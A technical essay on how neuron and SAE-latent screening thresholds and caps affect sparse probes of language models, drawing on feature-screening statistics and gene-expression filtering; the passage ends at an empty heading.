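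Zero may also be the wrong threshold, and *Neural FOXP2* (2026) notes that LAPE is sensitive to the definition of "active". *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) measures what a zero threshold misses. Its method compares each neuron's full range of activations across seven languages, rather than counting activations above zero, and selects neurons whose activations in one language overlap little with the rest. The researchers then replaced each selected neuron's activations with its mean over the other languages. The table gives the average rise in loss on Wikipedia text.

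| Model | Neurons selected by | Number | Rise in loss, target language | Rise in loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | New method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 0.049 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Both methods | 749 | 0.331 | 0.001 |
| SmolLM3-3B | New method only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 0.003 |

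Replacing the neurons that LAPE missed did about three times as much damage to the target language in Llama as replacing those that only LAPE selected, and nearly five times as much in SmolLM3, with about half as many neurons. The replacement favours the new method somewhat, because it moves each neuron by the same difference used to select it. But when the researchers moved random neurons in Llama by the same number of standard deviations, the loss rose by only 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected ones.

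Many of the missed neurons are less active in the target language than in others. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons had a negative average activation on English text, so they count as mostly inactive there under the above-zero rule. Yet changing them switched the model from English to another language in 75% of attempts on average, compared with 15% for English neurons with a positive average and 1% for those that LAPE selected. Changing LAPE's neurons worked best for switching the model to English, with a 97% success rate. A screen that uses only the above-zero rule could therefore find the neurons that produce English but miss those involved in switching away from it.

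Screening for language-specific neurons can also drop important neurons that languages share. Both methods found few neurons specific to Chinese, but replacing a group shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia by 1.24. Neurons that affect the loss are not necessarily useful for every purpose, though. Mondal and colleagues reported in 2025 that language-specific neurons did not help models transfer skills between languages.

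The meaning of zero also depends on where the activation is read. In a gated MLP, researchers in these studies usually read only the gate, σ(p_j · x), which is above zero on about 25% of tokens. The neuron's full activation, which includes the factor u_j · x, is above zero on about 50% of tokens in every language. When the researchers selected neurons in Llama by the full activation but still intervened on the gate, LAPE's ratio of target-language damage to other damage fell from 22.8 to 4.5, and the new method's ratio fell from 273.7 to 193.9.

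An above-zero rule for the full activation has a more basic problem, because the rescaling that makes a gated neuron's variance arbitrary can also reverse the sign of its activation. A neuron that was above zero on 10% of tokens would then be above zero on about 90%. The researcher should either use the absolute value or treat positive and negative activations as two separate units.

### Keeping the strongest activations at each token

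Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, take the second approach. They split each neuron by sign, keep the k strongest activations at each token (with k between 32 and 128), and set the rest to zero. One fixed threshold for the whole model would not work well, because in Qwen 3 the activation needed to enter the top k grows about tenfold from early to late layers. A threshold suited to late layers would set most early neurons to zero.

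They compared these thresholded neurons with transcoders, wide and sparse networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. In Gemma 3 4B, the thresholded neurons alone were a poor substitute for the full MLPs. When they added a learned linear map to the thresholded output, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell below that of the transcoders. The squared error in the MLP's output was still much higher than with transcoders, but much of that error apparently didn't affect the predictions.

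The result supports using top-k to find neurons that account for most of an MLP's effect. It doesn't show that the model can do without the weaker activations, because the researchers trained the map and an added constant to match the original model. The map and constant can make up for part of what the threshold removed, much as adding back the mean does in pruning. To test the screen itself, a researcher should also measure the damage without the learned correction.

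A higher threshold makes neurons look easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units, then asked it which unit a new excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features when the examples came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when they came from the whole range of activations. The strongest activations therefore show only part of what a neuron responds to.

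Bigrams, pairs of adjacent words such as "social security", show how misleading that picture can be. For each of 1,500 bigrams, Shabalin and Piotrowski fitted probes to single units in the first six layers, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. They then looked at the text on which the best unit fired most strongly:

| Model | Units | AUC with one unit, by layer | Strongest example contains the bigram |
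|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 0.96–0.99 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features | 0.98–0.99 | 21.7% |

The neurons predict the bigrams fairly well, but their strongest activations almost always occur on something else. The advantage of learned features also depends on how they were trained. The Qwen transcoder in the table was trained with a nested method that makes smaller parts of the dictionary work on their own. A plain top-k transcoder had a similar AUC, but only 2.6% of its strongest examples contained the bigram.

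The comparison also matters for firing-rate limits on learned features, because a low maximum risks removing the features with the best evidence of a counterpart in the model. Some transcoder features closely match a single MLP neuron in their input and output directions, and on average these fire more than ten times as often as other features. In Gemma 3 4B, they account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's gradients in the later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random seeds at one layer, and most features that recurred across the plain top-k transcoders also matched a single neuron. A minimum firing rate would mainly remove other features.

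A researcher can use the top k to shortlist neurons but should fit the probe to their continuous activations. If a bigram neuron responds at 2 to "social security" and at 20 to unrelated text, a threshold of 10 treats it as inactive on the examples where its activation indicates the label.

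## Capping the number of candidates by a ranking

A cap ranks the units by some score and keeps a number that the researcher chooses, say the top 1,024, whereas a variance threshold or a firing-rate limit can leave any number. The cap makes the amount of computation needed to fit the probe predictable, but whether a unit is kept then depends on the other units' scores as well as its own. A score high enough to keep a neuron in one layer can be too low in another layer where more neurons score highly.

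Statisticians studied such caps before anyone applied them to language models. They proved that, under certain conditions, one kind of ranking keeps every relevant variable.

### Sure independence screening

Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, consider the linear model

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β_pX_p + ε,

where p is the number of candidate variables, ε is random noise and most of the coefficients β_j are zero. Their method, sure independence screening (SIS), rescales each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, computes its correlation with Y, and keeps the d variables with the largest absolute correlations. They suggest setting d to n − 1 or n/log n, where n is the number of observations. With 6,000 training examples, n/log n is about 690, and a cap of 1,024 corresponds to about 9,400 examples.

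If Y is a label with two equally common classes, SIS ranks the variables by the difference between their class means divided by their standard deviation. This gives the same order as the two-sample t-statistic.

Fan and Lv prove that, under their conditions, the probability that SIS keeps every variable with a nonzero coefficient is

1 − O(exp(−Cn^(1−2κ)/log n)),

which tends to one as n grows. The number κ describes how weak the relevant variables can be. The most important condition is a minimum marginal correlation: the correlation between each relevant variable and Y, ignoring all other variables, must be at least a constant times n^(−κ). Another condition limits collinearity, the tendency of the variables to move together, by requiring that the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix grow no faster than n^τ. The theorem needs 2κ + τ < 1, and d has to grow faster than n^(2κ+τ),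 so weaker signals and stronger collinearity both call for a larger cap. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with a power of n.

The minimum correlation a neuron needs to pass the cap depends on the number of examples, n. For a rough calculation, suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, the cap is 1,024, and nearly all the neurons are unrelated to the label and vary independently. Their sample correlations then scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which puts the cutoff near 1.63/√n. With 6,000 examples, the cutoff is about 0.021, and a neuron with a true correlation of 0.05 passes about 99% of the time. With 100 examples, the cutoff is about 0.16, and the same neuron passes only about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for an irrelevant neuron.

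Real layers are less favourable because many neurons correlate with almost any label. If 1,024 neurons have true correlations above 0.2, a neuron at 0.05 will not rank in the top 1,024, however large the dataset is.

Fan and Lv's simulations show the effect of both sample size and collinearity. In one of them, three of 1,000 variables had equal effects on Y, and SIS kept n − 1 variables. With 50 observations, it kept all three relevant variables in 99% of runs when the candidates were independent and in 86% when every pair had a correlation of 0.9. With 20 observations, these figures fell to 20.5% and 8.5%.

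The theorem does not justify unsupervised screens, because its conditions concern the correlation with Y. SIS scales every variable to a variance of 1 before ranking, so ranking the same data by variance would leave all the variables tied. The theorem also covers only the variables that appear in the equation for Y. If Y is the label "this text is French", the theorem does not guarantee that the screen will keep neuron 7,204, which is equally necessary to the model in both languages.

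The theorem also doesn't strictly cover most sparse probes. Fan and Lv leave the extension to logistic regression open, and they assume that the variables, once decorrelated, have a distribution that looks the same in every direction. SAE latents are far from meeting this assumption because they are zero on most tokens. For probes, the theorem is best read as an explanation of when marginal rankings tend to work.

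### A relevant unit with zero correlation

The condition on marginal correlation can fail even in a very simple case. Suppose two neurons have activations X₁ and X₂, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Let Y = X₁ − 0.5X₂. Then

cov(X₂, Y) = 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.

When X₂ is high, X₁ tends to be high too, and the increase in X₁ raises Y by exactly as much as X₂ lowers it. A ranking by correlation with Y therefore puts X₂ at the bottom.

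The variance of Y is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, and its covariance with X₁ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A regression on X₁ alone therefore explains 0.75²/0.75 = 75% of the variance of Y, while a regression on both neurons explains 100%. Statisticians call a variable like X₂ a suppressor because it improves the prediction by removing an irrelevant part of another variable.

If Y is an output that the model computes from these two neurons, X₂ also has a causal effect. Replacing X₂ with its mean changes Y by half of X₂'s deviation from that mean. The average squared change is 0.25, a third of Y's variance. A researcher who screened by correlation with Y would probably never test this neuron.

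More data does not help, since the sample correlation of X₂ gets closer to zero. In a layer of 10,000 otherwise irrelevant neurons, a cap of 1,024 would keep X₂ about one time in ten. If many of the others correlate with Y, it would keep X₂ less often.

Fan and Lv simulated a similar case with four relevant variables. One of them had the largest coefficient in absolute value, about −10.6, but zero correlation with Y. With 1,000 candidates and up to 70 observations, SIS never kept all four. With 100 candidates and 70 observations, it kept all four in 74% of runs, though it was keeping 69 of the 100 candidates. The lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, did no better with 1,000 candidates, so a method that fits the variables jointly can fail here too.

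### Iterative, conditional and safe screening

Iterative SIS, also from Fan and Lv, screens variables by their correlation with Y and uses a penalised regression to select a few of those that pass. It then subtracts the prediction from Y, screens the remaining variables by their correlation with the residual, and repeats these steps until it has selected enough variables.

In the example with two neurons, the first round selects X₁. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a slope of 0.75 and leaves a residual of 0.25X₁ − 0.5X₂. The correlation between X₂ and this residual is −0.87, so the second round selects X₂. In the simulation with four relevant variables, iterative SIS kept all four every time.

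Iterative SIS can still miss neurons that predict the label only in combination. If two such neurons are each uncorrelated with the label, the first round may select neither, and the residual may never reveal them. Iteration can also make causal units harder to find. If a third neuron duplicates X₁, the residual is uncorrelated with that neuron once X₁ is in the regression. Iterative SIS therefore drops the duplicate, even if the model uses it and ignores X₁.

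Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the probing data. They recommend looking for these neurons by iterative pruning, which removes the selected neurons and refits the probe. The label stays the same between rounds, so neurons that carry the same information can be selected in successive rounds. A researcher who caps the number of candidates should repeat the ranking in every round, so that new neurons replace the removed ones.

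Conditional screening starts with variables that the researcher already considers relevant and scores every other variable by how much it adds to a regression containing them. If the starting set is X₁, X₂ has a coefficient of −0.5 and ranks highly. The method also lowers the rank of neurons that correlate with the label only through a known nuisance variable. For example, if the French passages are longer than the English ones, the researcher can include passage length in the starting set, and a neuron whose average only reflects length will score low. But a poor choice of starting set can create new suppressors.

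Safe rules have a narrower aim, which is to drop only variables that the lasso would give a weight of zero anyway. For a lasso that minimises ½‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁, a basic safe rule discards variable j if

|x_j · y| < λ − ‖x_j‖‖y‖(λ_max − λ)/λ_max.

Here x_j is the column of values for variable j, and y holds the observed values of Y. λ_max is the largest |x_k · y| over all variables, the point at which the penalty sets every weight to zero. The rule needs about as much computation as a ranking by correlation. Similar rules exist for logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

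In the two-neuron example, with all quantities measured per observation, λ_max is 0.75 and the rule discards X₂ only if λ exceeds about 0.40. The lasso gives X₂ a nonzero weight once λ falls below 0.25, so the rule never removes X₂ when the lasso would have used it. A cap by correlation can, because X₂ has zero marginal correlation.

A safe rule cannot guarantee how many variables will remain, and it discards few when the penalty is weak. All the lasso's limitations also still apply, since its selection can change from sample to sample and may omit units that the model uses. But the researcher can ignore the screen when interpreting the result, because fitting the probe to every unit would have given the same predictions.

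### The cap of 1,024 in Pythia

Researchers ranked neurons by class differences before sparse probing became common. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compares three ways to rank the 768 neurons in a BERT layer. The first uses the weights of a linear probe, the second uses the performance of a probe that models the activations as Gaussian, and the third, called Probeless, uses only how much a neuron's values differ between labels. The study pairs the ranking from one method with the probe from another, because a good probe can perform well even when the ranking is poor.

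Gurnee and colleagues considered this concern in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they probed seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) for more than 100 features, from programming languages to the occupations of named people. They also introduced optimal sparse probing, which searches for the best k neurons and can prove that it has found them.

But every probe in these experiments saw only the 1,024 neurons in its layer with the largest difference of class means. Gurnee and colleagues give computational cost as the reason, since the slower methods had to run on hundreds of features and many layers. Optimal sparse probing saw only the top 50 neurons and had a limit of 60 seconds. Both caps were fixed numbers, so they were much stricter in the larger models:

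| Model | Neurons per layer | Share kept by a cap of 1,024 | Share kept by a cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 50% | 2.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 33% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 4,096 | 25% | 1.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10,240 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 6.25% | 0.3% |

The proof of optimality therefore covers only sets of k neurons among the top 50, for one classification loss and one strength of regularisation, and only if the search finishes in time. Gurnee and colleagues note that for larger k the search often did not finish in time. There are about 537 million ways to choose eight neurons from 50, and about 10²⁹ ways to choose them from a layer of Pythia-6.9B. A suppressor outside the top 50 could improve the probe without invalidating the proof.

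### Model size and the cap

One of the main conclusions of Gurnee and colleagues is that representations become sparser on average as models grow. Some features gained a dedicated neuron in larger models, others split into finer features, and many hardly changed. To study this, they started with 256 neurons and repeatedly refitted the probe on fewer neurons, keeping those with the largest weights each time. They recorded the best F1 over all layers for each number of neurons, k.

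The cap probably had little effect on the results at k = 1. A neuron that classifies well on its own usually has a large difference between its class means, so the best single neuron should nearly always be among the top 1,024. The main exception is a neuron with small activations, whose class means can be close together even when it separates the classes perfectly.

At larger k, the cap could make a representation look either more or less sparse than it is. If the discarded neurons of Pythia-6.9B would have added useful information to a 256-neuron probe, the cap stops the F1 from rising as k grows, so a few neurons seem to account for nearly all of the probe's performance and the representation looks sparser. But if a suppressor outside the cap would have improved a four-neuron probe, excluding it lowers the F1 at k = 4 and makes the representation look less sparse. Pythia-70M loses fewer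 neurons in both cases because its probes choose from half the layer.

This doesn't overturn the conclusion, especially the part based on single neurons. A researcher could test the rest by keeping half the neurons in each layer (8,192 for Pythia-6.9B) and checking whether the curves for the larger models change. The logistic probes are fast enough to do this for a sample of features.

In the same study, probes for false statements performed poorly with few neurons and kept improving until k reached about 1,024, where accuracy was 90% in the best layer. The screen kept the same number of neurons, so the improvement may have stopped there because the probe had run out of candidates.

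### Six selection methods after one screen

Gurnee and colleagues compared six ways to choose k neurons from those left after screening. Each F1 in the table is measured on held-out data at the best layer and averaged over models and features. The last column gives the average running time.

| Selection method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
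| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The F-statistic compares the variation between classes with the variation within them, so unlike the raw difference of means, it adjusts for a neuron's scale.

All the methods except random choice perform similarly. Ranking by the difference of class means scores at most 1.6 points below the best method at k = 8 and takes about 1/27 as long as the L1 probe. This is good evidence that a simple ranking is enough for a predictive probe with few neurons.

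The comparison is weaker evidence that the ranking is nearly optimal among all the neurons in the layer. The screen used the same score as the simplest selection method, the difference of class means, so it could not change that method's choice. The method picks the same top eight neurons whether it starts from 1,024 neurons or from 16,384. The screen could remove neurons that the other methods would have chosen, so the comparison favours the difference of class means. A fairer comparison would fit at least the L1 probe to the whole layer.

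The paper leaves two details unclear that are worth checking in the released code before reusing the method. The first is whether the ranking ignored the sign of the difference. The formula in the appendix is signed, and the method is described as taking the highest scores, but the main text mentions absolute differences when it describes earlier rankings. In a layer of 16,384 neurons, more than 1,024 would almost certainly be more active on the positive class, so a signed ranking would discard every neuron that stops firing on French, even one that separates the languages perfectly.

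*ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a study of SAE latents in an image generator, provides some second-hand evidence for an absolute ranking. It reports following the official code for optimal sparse probing, with latents scaled by their standard deviation and the top 50 chosen by absolute difference of means. This is consistent with an absolute score in the original experiments, but an adaptation can change such details.

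The random neurons seem to have come from the 1,024 survivors rather than the whole layer, because the screen reportedly preceded probe training in all experiments. If so, they were already better than average, and the table understates how much the rankings improve on a truly random choice. The understatement would be greatest in the largest models, where the survivors are the top sixteenth of the layer. The experiments on model size used a different baseline, which combined all the neurons in a layer at random.

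The random sets in *NeuroActiSep* are a cleaner baseline because they come from all the neurons in each layer, so comparing against them measures the combined benefit of the screen and the selection method. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the average random set for every model and every set size up to 256 neurons. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the advantage lasted only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama.

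### Caps in probes from 2025 and 2026

Recent caps range from a few dozen units to more than 100,000. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, fitted probes to predict whether a language model's reasoning will end in a correct answer. They combined the MLP neurons from all layers of two Qwen3 models, kept the 131,072 with the highest F-statistics, and fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty. The AUC was between 0.67 and 0.76.

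The smaller model has roughly 170,000 neurons, so this cap keeps about three-quarters of them. That leaves many weakly correlated neurons available to the probe, but it does almost nothing to limit overfitting. The two sets of competition problems had 120 and 104 examples, with four-fifths used for training. The larger set therefore had 96 training examples, for which n/log n is 21. If all 170,000 neurons were independent of the label, the strongest chance correlation in a sample of this size would be about 0.44. The cap would keep that neuron, because it discards only the quarter with the weakest correlations, which are the least likely to cause overfitting.

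In the same study, Dong and colleagues used a much smaller cap of 256 for a classifier that predicts from the prompt whether the model is likely to fail. They chose the neurons for steering by average activation rather than by probe weights. Among neurons whose average activation had opposite signs for correct and incorrect reasoning, they kept the 50 with the largest difference between the two averages.

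The sign requirement has an advantage in a gated MLP, since rescaling a neuron by any nonzero factor multiplies both averages by that factor and doesn't affect whether their signs differ. The size of the difference is still arbitrary, so the final ranking is too. The requirement also excludes a neuron that averages 5 on correct reasoning and 1 on incorrect reasoning, even though that difference is probably larger than those of many neurons that pass.

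Steering these 50 neurons raised the smaller model's accuracy on the 2024 edition of a mathematics competition from 47.8% to 60.9%, while steering neurons chosen by probe weights lowered it to 43.5%. On the 2025 edition, steering the 50 neurons raised accuracy from 40.9% to 54.5%, and steering those chosen by probe weights raised it to 50.0%. These test sets contain only 23 and 22 problems, so each gain from the 50 neurons amounts to three problems. When Dong and colleagues steered 2,000 neurons instead of 50, accuracy on the 2024 problems was about six points lower. Choosing a cap for steering therefore involves another trade-off, because each extra neuron raises the chance of including an important one but also disturbs the model more.

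Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied monitors for rare behaviour, where a developer might have thousands of normal examples and only one to ten bad ones. Their SAE probes used the 1,024 latents with the largest absolute difference between class means. This was 6.25% of the latents in their main SAE for Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.6% of the 163,840 features in the transcoders they used for Qwen3.

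They acknowledge that the score favours latents with large activations. Suppose one latent averages 10 on spam and 8 on other emails, with a standard deviation of 10 within each class. A second averages 0.5 on spam and 0 on other emails, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first ranks higher because its averages differ by 2, compared with 0.5 for the second. But the classes overlap almost completely on the first latent and hardly at all on the second. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives 0.2 and 5, which reverses the order.

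The bias is worse when there are few positive examples. If a latent has a standard deviation of σ in both classes, the standard error of its difference is

σ√(1/n₊ + 1/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With one example of each, it is 1.41σ. Adding 1,749 negative examples lowers it only to about σ, because the single positive example remains just as noisy. A latent with a σ of 10 and no relation to spam will therefore often show a difference of 10 or more, far above that of the perfect detector. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that extra negative examples raised AUC by an average of about 0.05 for their best probes when there were one to ten positive examples, but an improved ranking of latents can explain only part of that at most.

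They also tried an SAE with about 262,000 latents instead of 16,384, and its probes performed worse, which they note matches a weak trend in earlier work. The cap could have contributed, since it kept 6.25% of the smaller dictionary and 0.4% of the larger one. As with the Pythia models, a fixed cap makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of the screen.

### How the best ranking depends on k

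A ranking that works well for choosing one neuron may not work well for choosing ten. In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, ranking by the difference of class means did better than ranking by the L1 probe's weights at k = 1 and k = 2, but worse from k = 3 onwards. A plausible reason is that the neurons with the largest differences often carry the same information, so the second and third add little to the first. An L1 probe is fitted to all the neurons together, and its penalty somewhat discourages duplicates.

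*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found the reverse in an experiment on correlated concepts, where the L1 ranking was better at small k and the difference of class means generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. Its L1 probe was given the full activation vector, whereas the one in the Pythia experiments was given only 1,024 neurons preselected by class means. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, and so may the correlated concepts. If most French texts in the data are also formal, a formality neuron has a large difference of means and can be the one neuron selected at k = 1, while an L1 probe can drop it because a French neuron makes it unnecessary.

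Both studies support choosing a ranking to suit the intended k, but they don't support a general rule about which ranking to use. Whether to adjust for each latent's scale also depends on k. Tyagi and Heimersheim cite earlier results in which this adjustment improved probes with fewer than 32 latents, while the raw difference was good enough for larger probes. That makes sense for prediction, since a large cap has room for both the large-magnitude latents and the informative ones. It is less reassuring for a researcher who will later pick five of the retained latents to interpret.

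*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared ranking SAE latents individually by F1 with an exhaustive search on small synthetic datasets. The two methods reached nearly the same best F1, but the ranking needed more latents to do so. On real data with TopK SAEs, regression needed the fewest latents, although the ranking generally reached the highest F1. Ranking latents individually may therefore work well enough for building a detector that can use 50 units, but be much less reliable for showing that a concept needs at least 50.

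### Setting the cap

When the goal is prediction, the researcher can choose the cap by measuring how much accuracy the probe loses. Baker's method ranks SAE latents by their share of total activation on image regions that show a concept, compared with regions that show other concepts. It then searches for the smallest number of top-ranked latents, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of the held-out accuracy of a probe on all the latents. Concepts that are harder to classify therefore get more latents.

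The search assumes that accuracy never falls as latents are added. Noisy estimates can violate this, so Baker records every size tried. The ranking and the probe also use different negative examples. The ranking compares horses with other objects, while the probe compares the horse with its background in the same image. A latent for animals in general could therefore help the probe a lot but rank too low to be included. Unless there is a reason for the difference, the ranking and the probe should use the same negatives.

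A simpler check is to double the cap until the held-out F1 stops improving, and to fit the probe to the whole layer for at least a few features. The ranking should use absolute differences divided by the standard deviation, computed from the training examples only. For theoretical work, Fan and Lv suggest a stricter separation that uses half of the sample to choose the variables and the other half to fit the model. This prevents a chance correlation from influencing both steps, but it leaves too little data for each step when there are few positive examples.

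Researchers comparing models or SAEs of different sizes should run the analysis twice, once with the same number of units and once with the same share of each layer. If the conclusion holds both times, the cap probably didn't produce it.

None of these checks protects causally important units that are unrelated to the label, which still need a separate ranking by attribution. Saving every unit's score and rank, including those below the cutoff, is also useful. A unit at rank 1,030 may differ from one at rank 1,020 only by sampling noise, and with the saved ranking the researcher can include units just below the cutoff when choosing discarded units to ablate.

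## What gene filtering teaches about thresholds and error rates

Gene-expression studies measure the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen samples, then look for genes that are more active in one class of samples than in another. Many studies discard some genes before this comparison, much as feature screening discards units before sparse probing. Statisticians have worked out which filters keep the error rates of the later tests correct, and those rules apply to probes too. But the main reason for filtering genes is measurement noise, and neural network activations have almost none.

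### Why geneticists filter before testing

The simplest analysis applies a t-test to each gene. A gene is "null" if its activity has nothing to do with the class, and the p-value is the probability that a null gene would show a difference at least as large as the one observed. If all 12,625 genes on a chip are null, about 631 will still have p-values below 0.05.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of null genes among those that a study reports. The usual way to control it, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of the m tested genes from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

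p_(i) ≤ iq/m,

where q is the target rate, such as 0.1. The study then reports the i genes with the smallest p-values. Halving m doubles every threshold, so a filter that removes mostly null genes makes the remaining differences easier to detect.

Geneticists can expect many genes to be uninformative, because some are inactive in the tissue under study and the chip may be unable to detect others. *RNA-Seq workflow* (2015), a guide to analysing sequencing data, makes a similar argument for weakly active genes, whose low counts are very noisy. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, a gene with an expected count of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, or 50% of the mean, while a gene with an expected count of 400 has a standard deviation of 20, or 5%. A 20% difference between classes would be hard to see in the first gene and fairly clear in the second.

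### Filtering by variance before a t-test

Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, tested this on leukaemia samples from 79 people, 37 of whom had a particular mutation. They ranked 12,625 genes by variance across all the samples, ignoring the mutation, and applied t-tests only to the higher-ranked ones. At an FDR of 10%, the filter increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Removing half the genes at random cut discoveries by about half, so the gain depended on which genes the filter removed, not just on running fewer tests.

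Filtering by average activity worked much less well. Once it removed more than a quarter of the genes, it led to substantially fewer discoveries than using no filter. The chip's readings differ widely between genes even when they are inactive, so a low average is weak evidence that a gene is inactive.

More discoveries are useful only if the error rate stays under control. Bourgon and colleagues show that p-values remain correct after filtering if, for null genes, the test statistic is independent of the filter statistic. The t-test and the variance filter meet this condition when the data are normally distributed. A null gene's values, after subtracting their mean, form a vector. The variance depends only on the vector's length, while the t-statistic depends only on its direction, because multiplying all the values by a positive constant leaves it unchanged. For normal data, length and direction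 are independent, so passing the filter doesn't change the distribution of a null gene's t-statistic. When a gene does differ between the classes, the difference adds to its variance, which is why the filter can help.

A permutation test doesn't assume that SAE latents are normally distributed, and they are far from it. The researcher shuffles the labels many times and counts how often a latent scores at least as high as it does with the real labels. Shuffling labels doesn't change a latent's variance or firing rate, so a screen based on either keeps the same latents every time and the p-values stay valid. If several tokens come from the same passage, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole passages, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

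### Filters that break the error rate

A filter that keeps genes with a high average in at least one class favours null genes whose average happens to be high in one class and ordinary in the other. If all genes are null with the same known mean and variance, and the filter requires a class average at least two standard errors above that mean, about 35% of the genes that pass will have p-values below 0.05, instead of 5%. Screens for language-specific neurons that require high activity in at least one language have the same weakness. This weakness matters little with millions of varied tokens, but could matter a lot with 100 passages.

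Ignoring the class labels when filtering is not always enough to keep the later test valid. Bourgon and colleagues describe a filter that clusters the samples into two groups and keeps the genes that differ most between them. If some genes differ strongly between the real classes, the clusters will nearly match those classes, and the filter becomes equivalent to the later test. They also advise against combining a variance filter with limma, a method that pools information across genes to estimate each gene's variance. Removing the low-variance genes distorts that estimate and can make the p-values too small.

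The most familiar screen for probes keeps the neurons with the largest standardised differences between class means, so testing the survivors on the same data produces too many false positives. Suppose a researcher keeps 1,024 of a layer's 10,000 neurons this way, and none of the 10,000 is related to the label. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 have p-values below 0.05, and all of them pass the screen, so 49% of the survivors would look significant. The researcher needs to test the survivors on new examples, or repeat the screen within every shuffle of a permutation test.

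van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, found this bias in simulations where 20% of the genes were not null and the target FDR was 5%. A filter on the difference between classes raised the actual FDR, and the effect grew as the filter removed more genes. Filters on variance or average activity caused little bias but also did little to help detect real differences. Filtering by average activity usually made detection worse.

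Van Iterson and colleagues also cite a yellow fever vaccine study in which filtering by the difference between classes increased the number of reported genes from 22 to 65 at a nominal FDR of 5%. The study's researchers checked 33 of the genes with a second method and confirmed 26. Van Iterson and colleagues put the actual FDR at 11–20%, although a gene can fail the second test without being a false positive.

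They conclude that researchers should generally avoid filtering before testing. This seems too strong, given the gain in the leukaemia study. Their own comparison on real data used limma, which Bourgon and colleagues warn against combining with a variance filter and which already recovers some of the power a filter might provide. But their objection to earlier work is fair. *Filtering for increased power for microarray data analysis* (Hackstadt and Hess, 2009) reported that variance filtering consistently increased the number of discoveries, which does not by itself show that the extra discoveries are real.

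Their most useful proposal for probing is a check that works with any screen. The researcher shuffles the labels, applies the screen and the test, and looks at the p-values of the features that pass the screen. These p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If small values are too common over repeated shuffles, the screen is biasing the test.

### A hidden minimum difference

A variance filter also excludes genes with small differences between classes, even if those differences are perfectly consistent. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of samples in the two classes, n their total, D the difference between the class means, s² the variance within classes and S² the overall variance. Then

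(n − 1)S² = (n − 2)s² + (n₁n₂/n)D².

If a gene is consistent enough that s² is nearly zero, almost all of its variance comes from D. A filter that requires S to be at least u therefore requires D to be at least about

u√(n(n − 1)/(n₁n₂)).

With three samples per class, this is 1.83u. Genes with larger p-values face a slightly lower minimum.

Geneticists usually measure activity on a logarithmic scale, so D corresponds to a ratio, or fold change. Bourgon and colleagues removed the half of the genes with the lowest variance, then compared three samples with the leukaemia mutation and three without it. This was roughly equivalent to testing every gene but accepting only those with a p-value below 0.01 and a fold change above 1.35.

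That side effect can be welcome in genetics, where a tiny difference may have no practical importance, but it is harder to justify for neurons. A fold change means the same for every gene, whereas the importance of a 0.01 difference in a neuron's activation depends on the neuron's outgoing weights.

### Measurement noise

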